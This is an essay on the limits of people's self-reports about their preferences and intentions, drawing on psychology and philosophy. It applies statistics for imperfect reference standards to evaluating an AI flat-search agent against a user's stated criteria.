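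Giving reasons for a belief can also strengthen it, which Crawford (2021) confirmed by repeating several experiments on political opinion. Giving reasons seems to strengthen a view when the reasons that come to mind agree with the person's initial feeling, and to shift it when they don't. Wilson and colleagues expect little change for something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and most of them are the real ones. They also cite evidence that concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it does not have the same effect. An agent may therefore change people's preferences less by asking "Which of these do you like?" than by asking "Why?"

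### When a false account sticks

The students with the posters gave reasons for their own opinions, but the choice-blindness experiments raise the further possibility that people who accept and defend an answer they never gave will go on believing it.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people at Lund University to mark on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools to the state. The researchers then went through four of the answers with each participant, after software had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out where they stood, while the other half also explained why. All could correct an answer by pressing a button. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes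 later and about a week later.

The researchers did this with 140 people and then repeated it with 232. In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows the share of later ratings on the opposite side from the participant's original answer, with the first experiment before the second.

| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later | About a week later |
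|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

When people accepted a false answer, their views moved about 21 points further towards it than when they corrected it, and were still about 13 points further after a week. Explaining an accepted answer added roughly 10 points to the shift (plausible range 3 to 16). In his thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg treats this kind of reasoning as an important part of what changes people's minds. How long people talked made no detectable difference when they accepted a false answer, but when they corrected it, those who had spent longer on it before correcting it shifted further towards it.

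These figures probably overstate how much a false answer changes an opinion. Participants had been less confident about the answers they failed to correct, and a weakly held opinion may cross the middle of the scale even when the answer is not altered. Comparing all altered answers with all untouched ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, opinions shifted modestly, by an average of about 12 points at first and 5 to 7 points after a week.

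In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had participants choose between pairs of faces, gave them the wrong photograph in some trials, and later had them choose between the same pairs again. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps. After a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and by the end of the experiment they also rated it as more attractive.

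This design avoids a problem with older research on how choosing affects liking. If people rate two faces equally, pick one and later rate it higher, the choice may have changed their preference, or they may already have slightly preferred that face and the first rating missed it. In a swap experiment, people come to like the face they turned down, whereas a hidden preference would have favored the one they chose.

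The evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. The 2014 study measured them within the experiment. Strandberg and colleagues cite another study of faces, by Taya and colleagues, in which the effect was gone after a week. Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe that they had picked a holiday destination without seeing the options, and found that their increased liking for it lasted two to three years.

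A principal who has approved the wrong flat and explained why may thus start to want flats like it. If the tester then asks what she originally wanted, her answer may be sincere and may accurately describe what she wants now, but the agent's mistake helped to produce it.

### Whether anything lies underneath

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at the University of Warwick and one of Johansson's co-authors on the 2014 paper, argues in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences. In his view, the brain improvises each thought as it is needed, so there is nothing deeper for people to discover by introspection.

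Chater argues partly from an illusion in reading. Software can track a reader's eyes and replace everything on the page with Xs except the dozen or so letters around the point where they are looking. Readers still feel that they have a whole page of text in front of them, because they find words wherever they look. Chater thinks people make the same mistake about their minds. Whenever they ask themselves what they want, they find an answer, so they assume it was there before they asked. He compares explaining oneself to explaining a character in a novel. A reader can give a good account of what Anna Karenina felt in her last hours, but there is no fact for the account to match beyond what Tolstoy wrote.

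The evidence in this section clearly shows that some answers depend on how and when someone asks, but not that all of them do. Participants in Lund rejected half of the false political answers, so they must have had something to compare them with. Chater replies that each improvised answer draws on memories of earlier ones, so people follow their own precedents much as judges do, which is why they stay recognisably themselves. But a person with many precedents for quiet bedrooms will choose and describe quiet bedrooms just as someone with a stored preference would, so the two views predict the same answers for most of a tester's purposes.

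Where people have chosen the same sort of thing many times, their preferences look stable. Strandberg and colleagues found that answers they had not altered moved by only a point or two on average over a week. They also cite Sears and Funk's finding that Americans' party loyalties remained stable over almost four decades. Wording also has a limited effect on preferences. Nobody prefers a 1 in 9 chance of $4 to a 1 in 9 chance of $40, however a researcher phrases the question. Preference reversals occur only when the options are close in value and good in different ways.

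The poster study's result depends on stable preferences, although people often cite it as evidence against them. The students could regret taking the cat poster only because their liking for other kinds of picture came back. Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, made a related argument in 2008 that people can have dispositions they discover through experience, such as a taste for a food they have not yet tried. Before that experience, they cannot report the preference and may construct a poor answer if asked, but the preference exists, so their answer can be wrong about it.

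### A mistaken report and a new answer

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the possibilities in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second that he calls them as they are, and the third that they are nothing until he calls them. Unlike the first umpire, the third cannot be wrong, because his call makes the pitch a ball or a strike.

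The woman could be wrong that the commute decided which flats she saved, because she is describing something that has already happened. But when she says that ten minutes are worth $80 a month to her, she may have had no figure until she spoke. If so, the tester cannot mark her answer as wrong, or fairly mark down an agent that acted the day before as if the figure were $50.

Asking again helps less than one would expect. If she says $80 on Monday and $120 on Thursday, she may have misremembered, changed her mind or made up a new figure, and the average, $100, is a number she never gave. If she says $80 both times, she may have had a settled view, or she may be repeating Monday's answer from memory. The tester learns more by asking in a different form, such as a choice between two flats that differ only in rent and journey time, and by looking at what she chose before anyone asked.

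An answer constructed in response to a question can still be useful. Once the user has thought about the trade and settled on $80, her agent has a rule it did not have before. She made a decision by answering, and she can report that decision more reliably than she can explain where the figure came from.

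## Knowing what one intends and knowing why

Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this difference late in their 1977 paper. They challenged people's knowledge of their own mental processes, but were much less sceptical about their knowledge of mental content, meaning the thoughts, feelings and plans a person has at a given moment. They were still guarded about emotions, evaluations and plans, saying that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit a person with "knowledge" (their quotation marks) of these that is at least quantitatively better than an observer's.

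They also listed intentions among the few things that can make someone better than an observer at explaining his own behaviour. A man who crosses the road to post a letter may seem to be avoiding a neighbour, and only he knows about the letter.

The concession is better supported for plans than for evaluations. Nisbett and Wilson themselves described studies in which people could not report that an experiment had changed their evaluations or motives, but described no comparable failure to report a plan. In the choice-blindness experiments, too, people pointed to the face they preferred and made mistakes only afterwards.

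Philosophers call the presumption that people are right about their own minds *first-person authority*. In *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, Manzotti and Perconti (2026) state a modest version of it, in which people normally have a special entitlement to speak about their own intentions but can still misdescribe them and need correcting. How far this entitlement extends depends on its source, which philosophers dispute.

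### Saying what one has decided

One view is that a person who states an intention is not observing anything. In *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) thought it useless to explain intention by introspection and started from what people say. "I am going to fail this exam" can be a prediction or a statement of intention, depending on how the speaker would justify it. Speaks (2004) fills in the example in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. A student who is predicting will offer evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class, while a student who intends to fail will say what makes failing attractive, perhaps that it will annoy her parents.

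Anscombe also imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Intention* (1998) explains that philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. "Send me five flats to view by Friday" works like the shopper's list. If the woman is sent only three, nobody would say that she had misreported what she wanted.

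On Anscombe's account, people also know what they are doing without watching themselves. Someone writing on a blackboard can say so with her eyes shut. Speaks gives two kinds of counterexample. In the first, a man presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether he is succeeding until he looks. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it at the time. Speaks thinks a weaker claim is still true, that whenever people act intentionally, there is something they believe they are doing, such as pressing hard. In the second kind, a self-deceived person acts intentionally but has false beliefs about why. Speaks sees no way to answer this objection. So even if people know what they are doing without observation, what they say about their reasons is more open to error than what they say they are doing.

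Moran (2002), in *Authority and Estrangement*, applies a related idea to beliefs and other attitudes. If someone asks a man whether he believes it will rain, he thinks about the weather, not himself. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because he answers a question about his mind by considering a question about the world. Similarly, a woman who wonders whether she intends to take a job normally thinks about the job and answers by deciding whether to take it. Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal. *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* summarises his position as being that such knowledge carries authority without resting on inference or evidence. Someone who concludes from a pattern in her own behaviour that she resents her brother may be right, but she has found it out much as a friend might.

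Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Moran's account runs into circularity or regress for beliefs people form by deliberating, and also seems inadequate for beliefs they form in other ways. The second problem seems at least as serious for aims, because people drift into some of them without ever asking whether to have them.

### Declaring one aim and pursuing another

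Suppose the woman tells her agent in February that she intends to move by the end of June. By May she has turned down every flat it found, each for a different reason, and has extended the lease on her current one. When the agent asks again, she sincerely says she still intends to move by the end of June.

Anscombe did not think that a person's word always settles what she intends. A person can have a complete intention and never act on it, because something prevents her or she changes her mind. Anscombe thought this tempts people to look for intentions only inside the mind, whereas she wanted to look first at what a person does. Speaks is not persuaded by the argument he finds in this passage. People learn about each other's intentions by watching each other act, but they also learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, and electrons do not depend on the blips.

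Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that the water is poisoned. He says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Other people can check whether pumping is his job and whether he did anything the job did not require, but beyond that they have only his word.

Another of her tests fits the woman's case better. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another has to treat "but if you do that, it won't happen" as an objection. The agent could therefore point out to the woman that at this rate she will still be in her old flat in July. If she relaxes her conditions or explains how she will manage anyway, that is good evidence that she has the aim. If she agrees and goes on exactly as before, she probably has only a wish.

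Moran discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a gambler has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds himself near a gaming table. He can look at his record, as any observer could, and conclude that he will probably play. He can also ask himself whether to play, and answer no. Moran thinks the gambler would be evading something if he treated his resolution only as a fact about himself for predicting his behaviour.

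This gives the woman authority over what she is resolving to do in May, but much less over what she has been pursuing since February, which her friends may see more clearly than she does. If a tester asks her in May what she wanted in February, she has to remember and interpret, and she can make the usual mistakes.

### Reading one's own mind

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) argues that people learn about their own thoughts with the same mental capacity they use to work out other people's thoughts from what those people do and say. Psychologists call this capacity mindreading. In his view, people have no special route to their own decisions. They have more evidence in their own case, including feelings, mental images and the words they say silently to themselves, but they interpret it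 so quickly that they don't notice themselves doing it. Carruthers defends this view at length in his book *The Opacity of Mind*.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers accepts that people know their perceptions, mental images and current feelings of wanting or liking without interpretation, but denies this for judgements, decisions, beliefs and intentions. On his view, the woman knows directly that she feels drawn to a flat but has to infer that she has decided to take it. On Moran's account, she knows her decision more securely than her feeling.

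The disagreement is largely about inner speech. When a smoker thinks it over and silently says, "I'll stop smoking," Moran can treat this as the smoker making up his mind. Carruthers replies that the words lead to action only if the smoker also understands them, takes them to apply to himself and has decided to do what they say. The words are therefore evidence of the decision rather than the decision itself. Anscombe would have accepted part of this, since she pointed out that a person can say the words of a resolution to himself without having the intention. But it doesn't follow that someone who has decided needs the words to find out that he has.

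Carruthers also appeals to experiments. Peters (2013), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, reviews several of them:

- Researchers flashed the instruction "walk" to the right hemisphere of Joe, a patient with a divided brain. He got up and left, and explained that he wanted to get a Coke.
- People who nodded while listening to an unpersuasive message were more likely to think that they agreed with it.
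- People who had written an essay defending a claim they disagreed with moved towards the claim if they unexpectedly received money before stating their opinion.

In 3:16's interview *mind reader*, Carruthers says that right-handed people feel less confident in statements they have written with their left hand, and that others who see the shaky writing also judge the writer to be hesitant.

The nodding and handwriting results are good evidence that people use their own bodies as clues to how much they agree with something or how sure they are. The results are weaker evidence about intentions. Joe misreported an intention, but, like P.S. with his shovel, he was explaining an action after the fact without knowing its cause. None of these experiments asked people about a plan they had not yet begun to carry out.

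Carruthers also relies on a 1992 study by Brasil-Neto and colleagues. They asked people to raise either index finger when they heard a click, and used a magnet to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement. People tended to raise the finger opposite the stimulated side. According to Carruthers, the participants said they had decided to raise it. Peters found no record of this in the original paper. Brasil-Neto and colleagues wrote only that 80% of participants were unaware that the magnet had affected their responses.

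Even if the participants did claim to have wanted to move that finger, they may have been right, because the magnet could have produced an urge to move it. Fried and colleagues reported a similar effect in 1991. When they passed a weak current through electrodes over a nearby part of patients' brains, the patients reported an urge to move a particular body part. A stronger current made that body part move.

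Peters's other objection comes from two rare disorders. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that does things they don't intend. One patient's hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth at dinner, to her dismay. People with utilization behaviour automatically use whatever is in front of them, such as a toothbrush in a doctor's office, and see nothing odd in it. If people learn their intentions only by interpreting their own behaviour, one might expect both kinds of patient to invent an intention that fits, but patients with an anarchic hand do not. Carruthers could say that the capacity for interpretation is intact in one disorder and damaged in the other. However, one patient had an anarchic left hand and utilization behaviour in the right, and was troubled only by the left, so the same capacity would have to be both intact and damaged.

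That is a problem for the theory but doesn't refute it. The patient is a single case, and Peters accepts that there may be another explanation that fits the theory, perhaps involving how the brain monitors each movement. The simplest compromise is that people sometimes know their intentions directly and sometimes infer them. Carruthers objects that his theory is simpler because it needs only one mechanism, but that matters little if there is good evidence of a second.

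Whether people know their own minds directly or by interpretation matters less to a tester than one might expect. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person can learn about her own mind by interpretation and still know it much better than anyone else does, because she can get the relevant information more easily. A person could also have direct access and often be wrong. Carruthers warns that more information doesn't always produce more reliable conclusions. Still, if the woman has been telling herself for a week that she must find a flat by Friday, she has evidence that her agent lacks.

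### The feeling of intending

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) tried to make people feel they had intended something they had not done. A participant and an actor posing as another participant rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of many small objects, stopping every half minute or so, while the participant heard words through headphones. On some trials the actor forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard its name shortly before or after the stop. Participants then rated how far they had intended each stop or merely allowed it to happen.

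Participants claimed more intention when they heard the word five seconds or one second before the stop than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a matching thought comes just before it and nothing else seems to have caused it.

This is fair evidence that the feeling of having caused something can be mistaken. But the participants shared control of the board with someone else, so they had good reason to be unsure who had stopped it. They were also rating a stop that had already happened, which is very different from announcing in advance that they would stop on the swan.

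The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, asked participants to flex a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. The reported time was on average about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Scalp electrodes recorded a slow change in voltage, called the *readiness potential*, that began more than 500 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Many people have taken this to mean that the brain decides first and the person finds out about a third of a second later.

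*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene, 2012) offers another explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. A person who has agreed to move at some point, with no reason to choose one moment over another, may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. The average of recordings that all end just after a crossing will show a gradual rise beforehand, even if the person had not decided to move when the rise began.

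The researchers tested this by interrupting participants with unexpected clicks and asking them to move at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a similar slow change in voltage, although the participants could not have been preparing for the clicks. If this explanation is right, the decision comes near the end of the rise, much closer to the moment Libet's participants reported. Researchers still dispute how to interpret the readiness potential, but it is no longer clear evidence that people learn of their decisions late.

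Libet's result would have little bearing on plans even under the original interpretation. His participants had decided to flex their wrists when they agreed to the instructions, before any recording began. He timed the last impulse in carrying out that plan, and the exact moment of the movement was arbitrary. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues found the usual readiness potential when people pressed a button arbitrarily, but not when the press decided which of two charities would receive a donation. A woman who spends a week deciding when to move house can state her plan, notice a problem with it and revise it. Becoming aware of each step a third of a second late would not make her statement of the plan false.

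### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have much better evidence on whether people carry out the plans they report. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and about 82,000 people. He found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people said they intended and what they later did, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

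Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn (2013) used ten studies of physical activity to look at who fails to follow through. The table shows the share of all participants in each group. The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Were active | Were not active |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be active | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to be active | 2% | 21% |

Nearly half of the people who intended to exercise did less than they had intended, while very few of those who did not intend to exercise did so. Sheeran had found a similar pattern for several health behaviours. For exercise, then, people who say they don't intend to do it predict their behaviour better than people who say they do. The pattern may well reverse for temptations, since people often eat cake they meant to refuse.

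These correlations do not show that the intention produced the behaviour, because a habit could produce both. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by about two thirds of a standard deviation and behaviour by about one third, so changing what people intend does change what they do.

A person who fails to follow through may still have stated her intention accurately. Anscombe noted that an expression of intention can be false because the person is lying or because she doesn't carry it out, and in the second case she need not have lied or been mistaken about her own mind. She may fall ill, forget, run out of time or change her mind. Research on planning supports this. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of plans in the form "if it is eight o'clock on Monday, I will phone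 the letting agent" and found that adding such a plan to a goal raised people's success in reaching it by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. If failures came mostly from people claiming goals they did not have, deciding when and where to act should not have helped so much.

Some failures to act on a stated intention must come from people who never quite had the intention. Researchers usually measure intentions with a rating scale, and a person who ticks "likely" may be expressing a hope or giving the answer that a researcher studying exercise would like to hear. The correlation between stated intentions and behaviour doesn't show how many people did either.

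### Goal, detail and motive

The woman might tell her agent, "Find me five flats to view by Friday, all within half an hour of the office, because I can't stand commuting."

The evidence casts least doubt on her statement that she intends to view five flats by Friday. That became her goal when she decided on it, and none of these experiments shows that people are often wrong about a plan they have just made and can still change. Dropping the goal on Wednesday would not make what she said on Monday false. Her agent has more reason to ask again if her actions keep suggesting a different goal.

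The half-hour limit is as secure as the goal if she has thought about it and settled on it. If she made up the figure while speaking, it may still be a genuine instruction, but it is weak evidence of what she would do if she saw a lovely flat forty minutes away.

How far we can trust what she says about her motive depends on the kind of reason she gives. Anscombe noticed that one intention often explains another. The woman wants the list by Friday so that she can view flats on Saturday, and wants to view them on Saturday so that she can sign a lease before her job starts. These reasons are further plans, and she knows them about as well as she knows the goal. If she says "I can't stand commuting", she may be accurately describing how she feels on a train. But as an explanation of why she prefers some flats to others, it is a claim about causes, and the evidence from the stockings, jam and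 photograph studies applies in full. She can still turn it into an instruction by telling the agent to rule out any flat with a long commute.

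## How errors in a stated intent distort the check

The tester checks the AI against the woman's stated reasons for preferring some flats to others, and those reasons may contain errors. How much they distort the check depends on how many there are and whether the AI makes the same ones. Statisticians worked out most of the arithmetic for medical tests, and it also applies here.

Suppose the agent goes through 100 listings and decides whether she would want to view each one. Assume for now that every listing has a right answer. The tester cannot see the right answers and instead applies her stated criteria to each listing and counts how often the agent's verdict matches the result.

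### Scoring yes-or-no verdicts

The calculation uses three quantities:

- True agreement, *a*, is the share of listings on which the agent's verdict is right.
- The error rate, *e*, is the share on which her stated criteria give the wrong verdict.
- Measured agreement, *m*, is the share on which the agent's verdict matches her criteria. This is the only score the tester sees.

With only two possible verdicts, the agent matches her criteria when both are right and also when both are wrong. Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that the agent is as likely to be right where her criteria fail as where they work. Then:

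m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If her criteria are wrong about 10 listings in 100, an agent that is right about every listing scores 90%, because it disagrees with her criteria on those ten. An agent that applies her criteria makes the same ten mistakes and scores 100%, so the tester would pick it even though it is right about only 90 listings.

The table shows the scores of three agents whose errors are independent of hers.

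| True agreement | Score if her criteria are wrong 2.5% of the time | Score if wrong 10% of the time | Score if wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 90% | 70% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| 70% | 69% | 66% | 58% |

Errors in the reference lower the scores of good agents and push all scores closer together. In the last column, a perfect agent is only 12 points ahead of one that gets 30 listings wrong.

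An error rate of 2.5% is realistic for questions with clear answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had an AI model mark other models' answers to maths problems, multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage. Eleven people independently marked a sample and gave the same verdict 97.5% of the time. Stated criteria for a flat are probably wrong more often.

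A tester who knows the error rate can run the formula backwards:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an error rate of 10%, a score of 82% implies true agreement of 0.72 / 0.80, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen introduced a more general version of this formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), to correct for the fact that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply it to AI models that mark other models' answers. They use one rate for how often the marker accepts a right answer and another for how often it accepts a wrong one. The formula above is the special case where those rates are 1 − e and e.

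The correction magnifies noise in the score because it divides by 1 − 2e. With 100 listings, chance typically moves a score of 70% by nearly 5 points either way. At an error rate of 30%, the correction turns that variation into more than 11 points. The result also depends heavily on the error rate, which the tester has to estimate. A score of 82% implies true agreement of about 86% if her criteria are wrong 5% of the time, and about 96% if they are wrong 15% of the time.

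Estimating the error rate also takes work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of AI models, in which one model answered hard multiple-choice questions and the other graded its answers. Only six pairings would have needed fewer human checks to correct for the grader's errors than to grade a random sample of the answers by hand. The woman may likewise find it quicker to look at the agent's choices herself than to help a tester measure how reliable her criteria are.

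*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two AI models' scores with the same error rates can bias the comparison between them if the marker treats the models differently. The bias can become severe when the marker is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The tester would risk this bias if she used the same correction for an agent that had read her statement and one that had not.

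Replacing a faulty reference can change a study's conclusion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) scored people's readings of medical images against the original labels and against an independent standard set by radiologists. Without AI help, people scored 60.4% on the original labels and 78.4% on the independent standard. Part of that rise is misleading, because the second comparison left out ambiguous cases and 21 of the 27 that remained had the same right answer. Always giving that answer would have scored 77.8%. When the researchers gave both answers equal weight, accuracy still rose from 60.4% to 76.4%. The apparent benefit of AI help shrank from 4.9 points to 2.4, which could be chance.

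### When the AI makes the same mistakes

Suppose the agent scores 95% and the tester believes the woman's criteria are wrong 10% of the time. The correction gives a corrected accuracy of 0.85 / 0.80, or 106%, which is impossible. With independent errors, even a perfect agent would score about 90%. A clearly higher score means that the agent repeats some of her mistakes or that she makes fewer than the tester thought.

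The tester can still work out a range without assuming independence. The agent's verdict differs from her criteria on 5 of the 100 listings, and her criteria are wrong on 10. If all 5 are among the 10, the agent has corrected five of her mistakes and repeated the other five, so it is right on 95 listings. If none are, it has repeated all ten mistakes and added five of its own, so it is right on 85. True agreement is therefore between 85% and 95%. Her criteria are right on 90% of listings, so the tester can't tell whether the agent does better or worse than a simple filter built from them.

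*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) calculates ranges like this for medical tests. In one example, the standard test is right 90% of the time and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test could then be right 80% to 100% of the time. It may therefore be better than the standard test, but a study that treats the standard test as perfect can never show this. If the new test repeats at least half of the standard test's mistakes, the range narrows to between 80% and 90%.

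Obradović also applied the method to a rapid COVID-19 test. In the study behind its emergency authorisation, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. But a swab that picks up no virus makes both tests negative, so the comparison does not count that infection as missed. Assuming the PCR test misses 10% of infections and gives no false alarms, Obradović estimated that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

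The woman's remark about the commute can have the same effect as a bad swab. If the tester's reference and the agent's instructions both come from that remark, they will be wrong about the same flats. An agent that has never seen the remark might make the same mistake, because it could have learned from people's writing that someone moving for work cares about the commute, and she may have relied on the same belief to explain herself.

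Dependence can also lower an agent's score. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it can bias apparent performance in either direction. An agent that learned from her saved listings might be right about all ten flats that her criteria get wrong, and wrong about ten others. It would be right 90% of the time but score 80%, slightly below the 82% that the formula predicts.

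### Comparing weights

A tester may also want to know whether the agent gives size, commute and rent the same importance as she does. To find out, she can compare three lists of weights: those she states, those her choices imply, and those the agent uses. In the studies of people choosing homes, stated weights correlated with those inferred from choices at about 0.80 on average. If this is true of her, and the agent's weights correlate at 0.90 with the ones she stated, their correlation with the weights her choices imply could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, so the agent may not follow her choices closely.

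To see why, subtract the average from each list and picture the list as an arrow, with one dimension for each attribute. The correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.90 is about 26 degrees. The angle between the agent's arrow and the one for her choices cannot be more than the sum of the two, 63 degrees, or less than the difference, 11 degrees. Writing *r* for the correlation between her statement and her choices, and *s* for the one between the agent and her statement, the limits are:

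rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) = 0.72 ± 0.26

The middle value, 0.72, is the one to expect if the agent's departures from her statement are unrelated to her statement's departures from her choices. An agent that copied her stated weights exactly would score 1 against her statement and 0.80 against her choices. The tester would rank it above an agent that matched her choices exactly, which would score only 0.80 against her statement. For films, where stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.57, an agent whose weights correlated at 0.90 with the statement could correlate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.87 with the choices.

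Weights fitted to choices are themselves estimates. Morris and colleagues fitted models that assume each attribute counts the same regardless of the others. No single weight for balconies would describe someone who wants one only if there is no park nearby. Additional analyses suggested that their participants did not depart far from the models' assumptions, but their simulations showed that they needed many choices to measure one person's weights accurately. A month of saved listings may not provide enough.

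Even a small error of this kind widens the range. If the fitted weights correlated at 0.95 with the weights she actually uses, the agent's correlation with her actual weights could be from 0.16 to 1.

### Asking again

Suppose the tester asks her directly about each of the 100 listings instead of using her criteria, and she gets ten wrong at random because she is tired or misreads the details. If the tester repeats the exercise a week later and she makes ten new random errors, her answers will differ on about 18 listings. The tester can infer the 10% error rate from that 18%. Asking a third time and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to just under 3%.

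Suppose instead that she is wrong about ten listings because she falsely believes that the commute matters most to her. A week later she will apply the same belief and give the same answers. The tester will see no disagreement and estimate an error rate of zero, and the majority answers from three rounds will contain the same ten mistakes.

Medical statisticians allow for correlated errors when doctors repeat a test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* describes a model for a bowel cancer test that doctors use twice. The model lets the two results be correlated even among people with the same true condition, so the second result does not count as independent evidence.

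Agreement among judges who share a habit doesn't show that they are right, just as one person repeating an answer doesn't show that it is correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI models rate legal reasoning. The models ranked the experiment's settings in much the same order, but the ranking closest to the human one correlated with it at only 0.33.

### Two imperfect tests

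Doctors often have to judge a new test without a perfect one to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is ill. Researchers give both tests to two groups with different rates of the disease.

The example uses results from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri for two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine.

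| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Most of the 13 disagreements in the school district were probably false alarms, because few people there had tuberculosis. In the sanatorium, where most people had it, most of the 68 disagreements were probably missed cases.

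The exact solution depends on having as many separate figures as unknowns. In each group, the percentages for the four results add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth, and two groups give six separate figures. There are also six unknowns: each test's rate of false alarms, each test's rate of missed cases, and the share of people with tuberculosis in each group. Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and gave false alarms for 0.7% of healthy people, while the Tine test missed 3.1% of cases and gave false alarms for 1.6% of healthy people.

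They checked the estimates of missed cases against 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. The check was not entirely independent because the patients came from the same sanatorium study, and it could not test the estimates of false alarms.

The method needs three assumptions:

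- The condition is more common in one group than in the other.
- Each test has the same error rates in both groups.
- The tests make their errors independently, both among people who are ill and among people who are not.

Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The two skin tests in their own example fit this badly because both rely on the body's reaction to the same substance, and Obradović cites them as tests that may share errors. The culture results suggest that any shared errors did little harm to the estimates of missed cases.

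To use the method on the woman, a tester would need two groups of listings, perhaps one from a general website and one a friend had already narrowed down, and two imperfect signs of whether she wants each flat. Her stated criteria and the listings she saved might serve as the signs, since they come from different kinds of evidence. If the tester instead paired her criteria with the verdicts of an agent that follows them, the two would agree almost everywhere, and the tester would wrongly conclude that both were nearly free of error. The error rates might also differ between the groups. If the friend had kept only central flats, a rule about the commute would go wrong less often, or at least differently, in that group.

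A tester with three independent signs does not need a second group. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops this approach for data that AI models have labelled, using at least three sets of measurements. It suggests that human labels can help even when they are less accurate than the models' labels, because people may make different mistakes from the models. In the example of the flats, a friend who had gone to viewings with the woman could provide a third sign, but a friend who had only heard her talk about the commute would probably repeat her mistake.

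The results rarely show whether the independence assumption holds. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), reports that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data well and still give different error rates. A tester therefore has to defend the assumption by explaining where each sign comes from.

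### Wrong reasons, missing criteria and unsettled wishes

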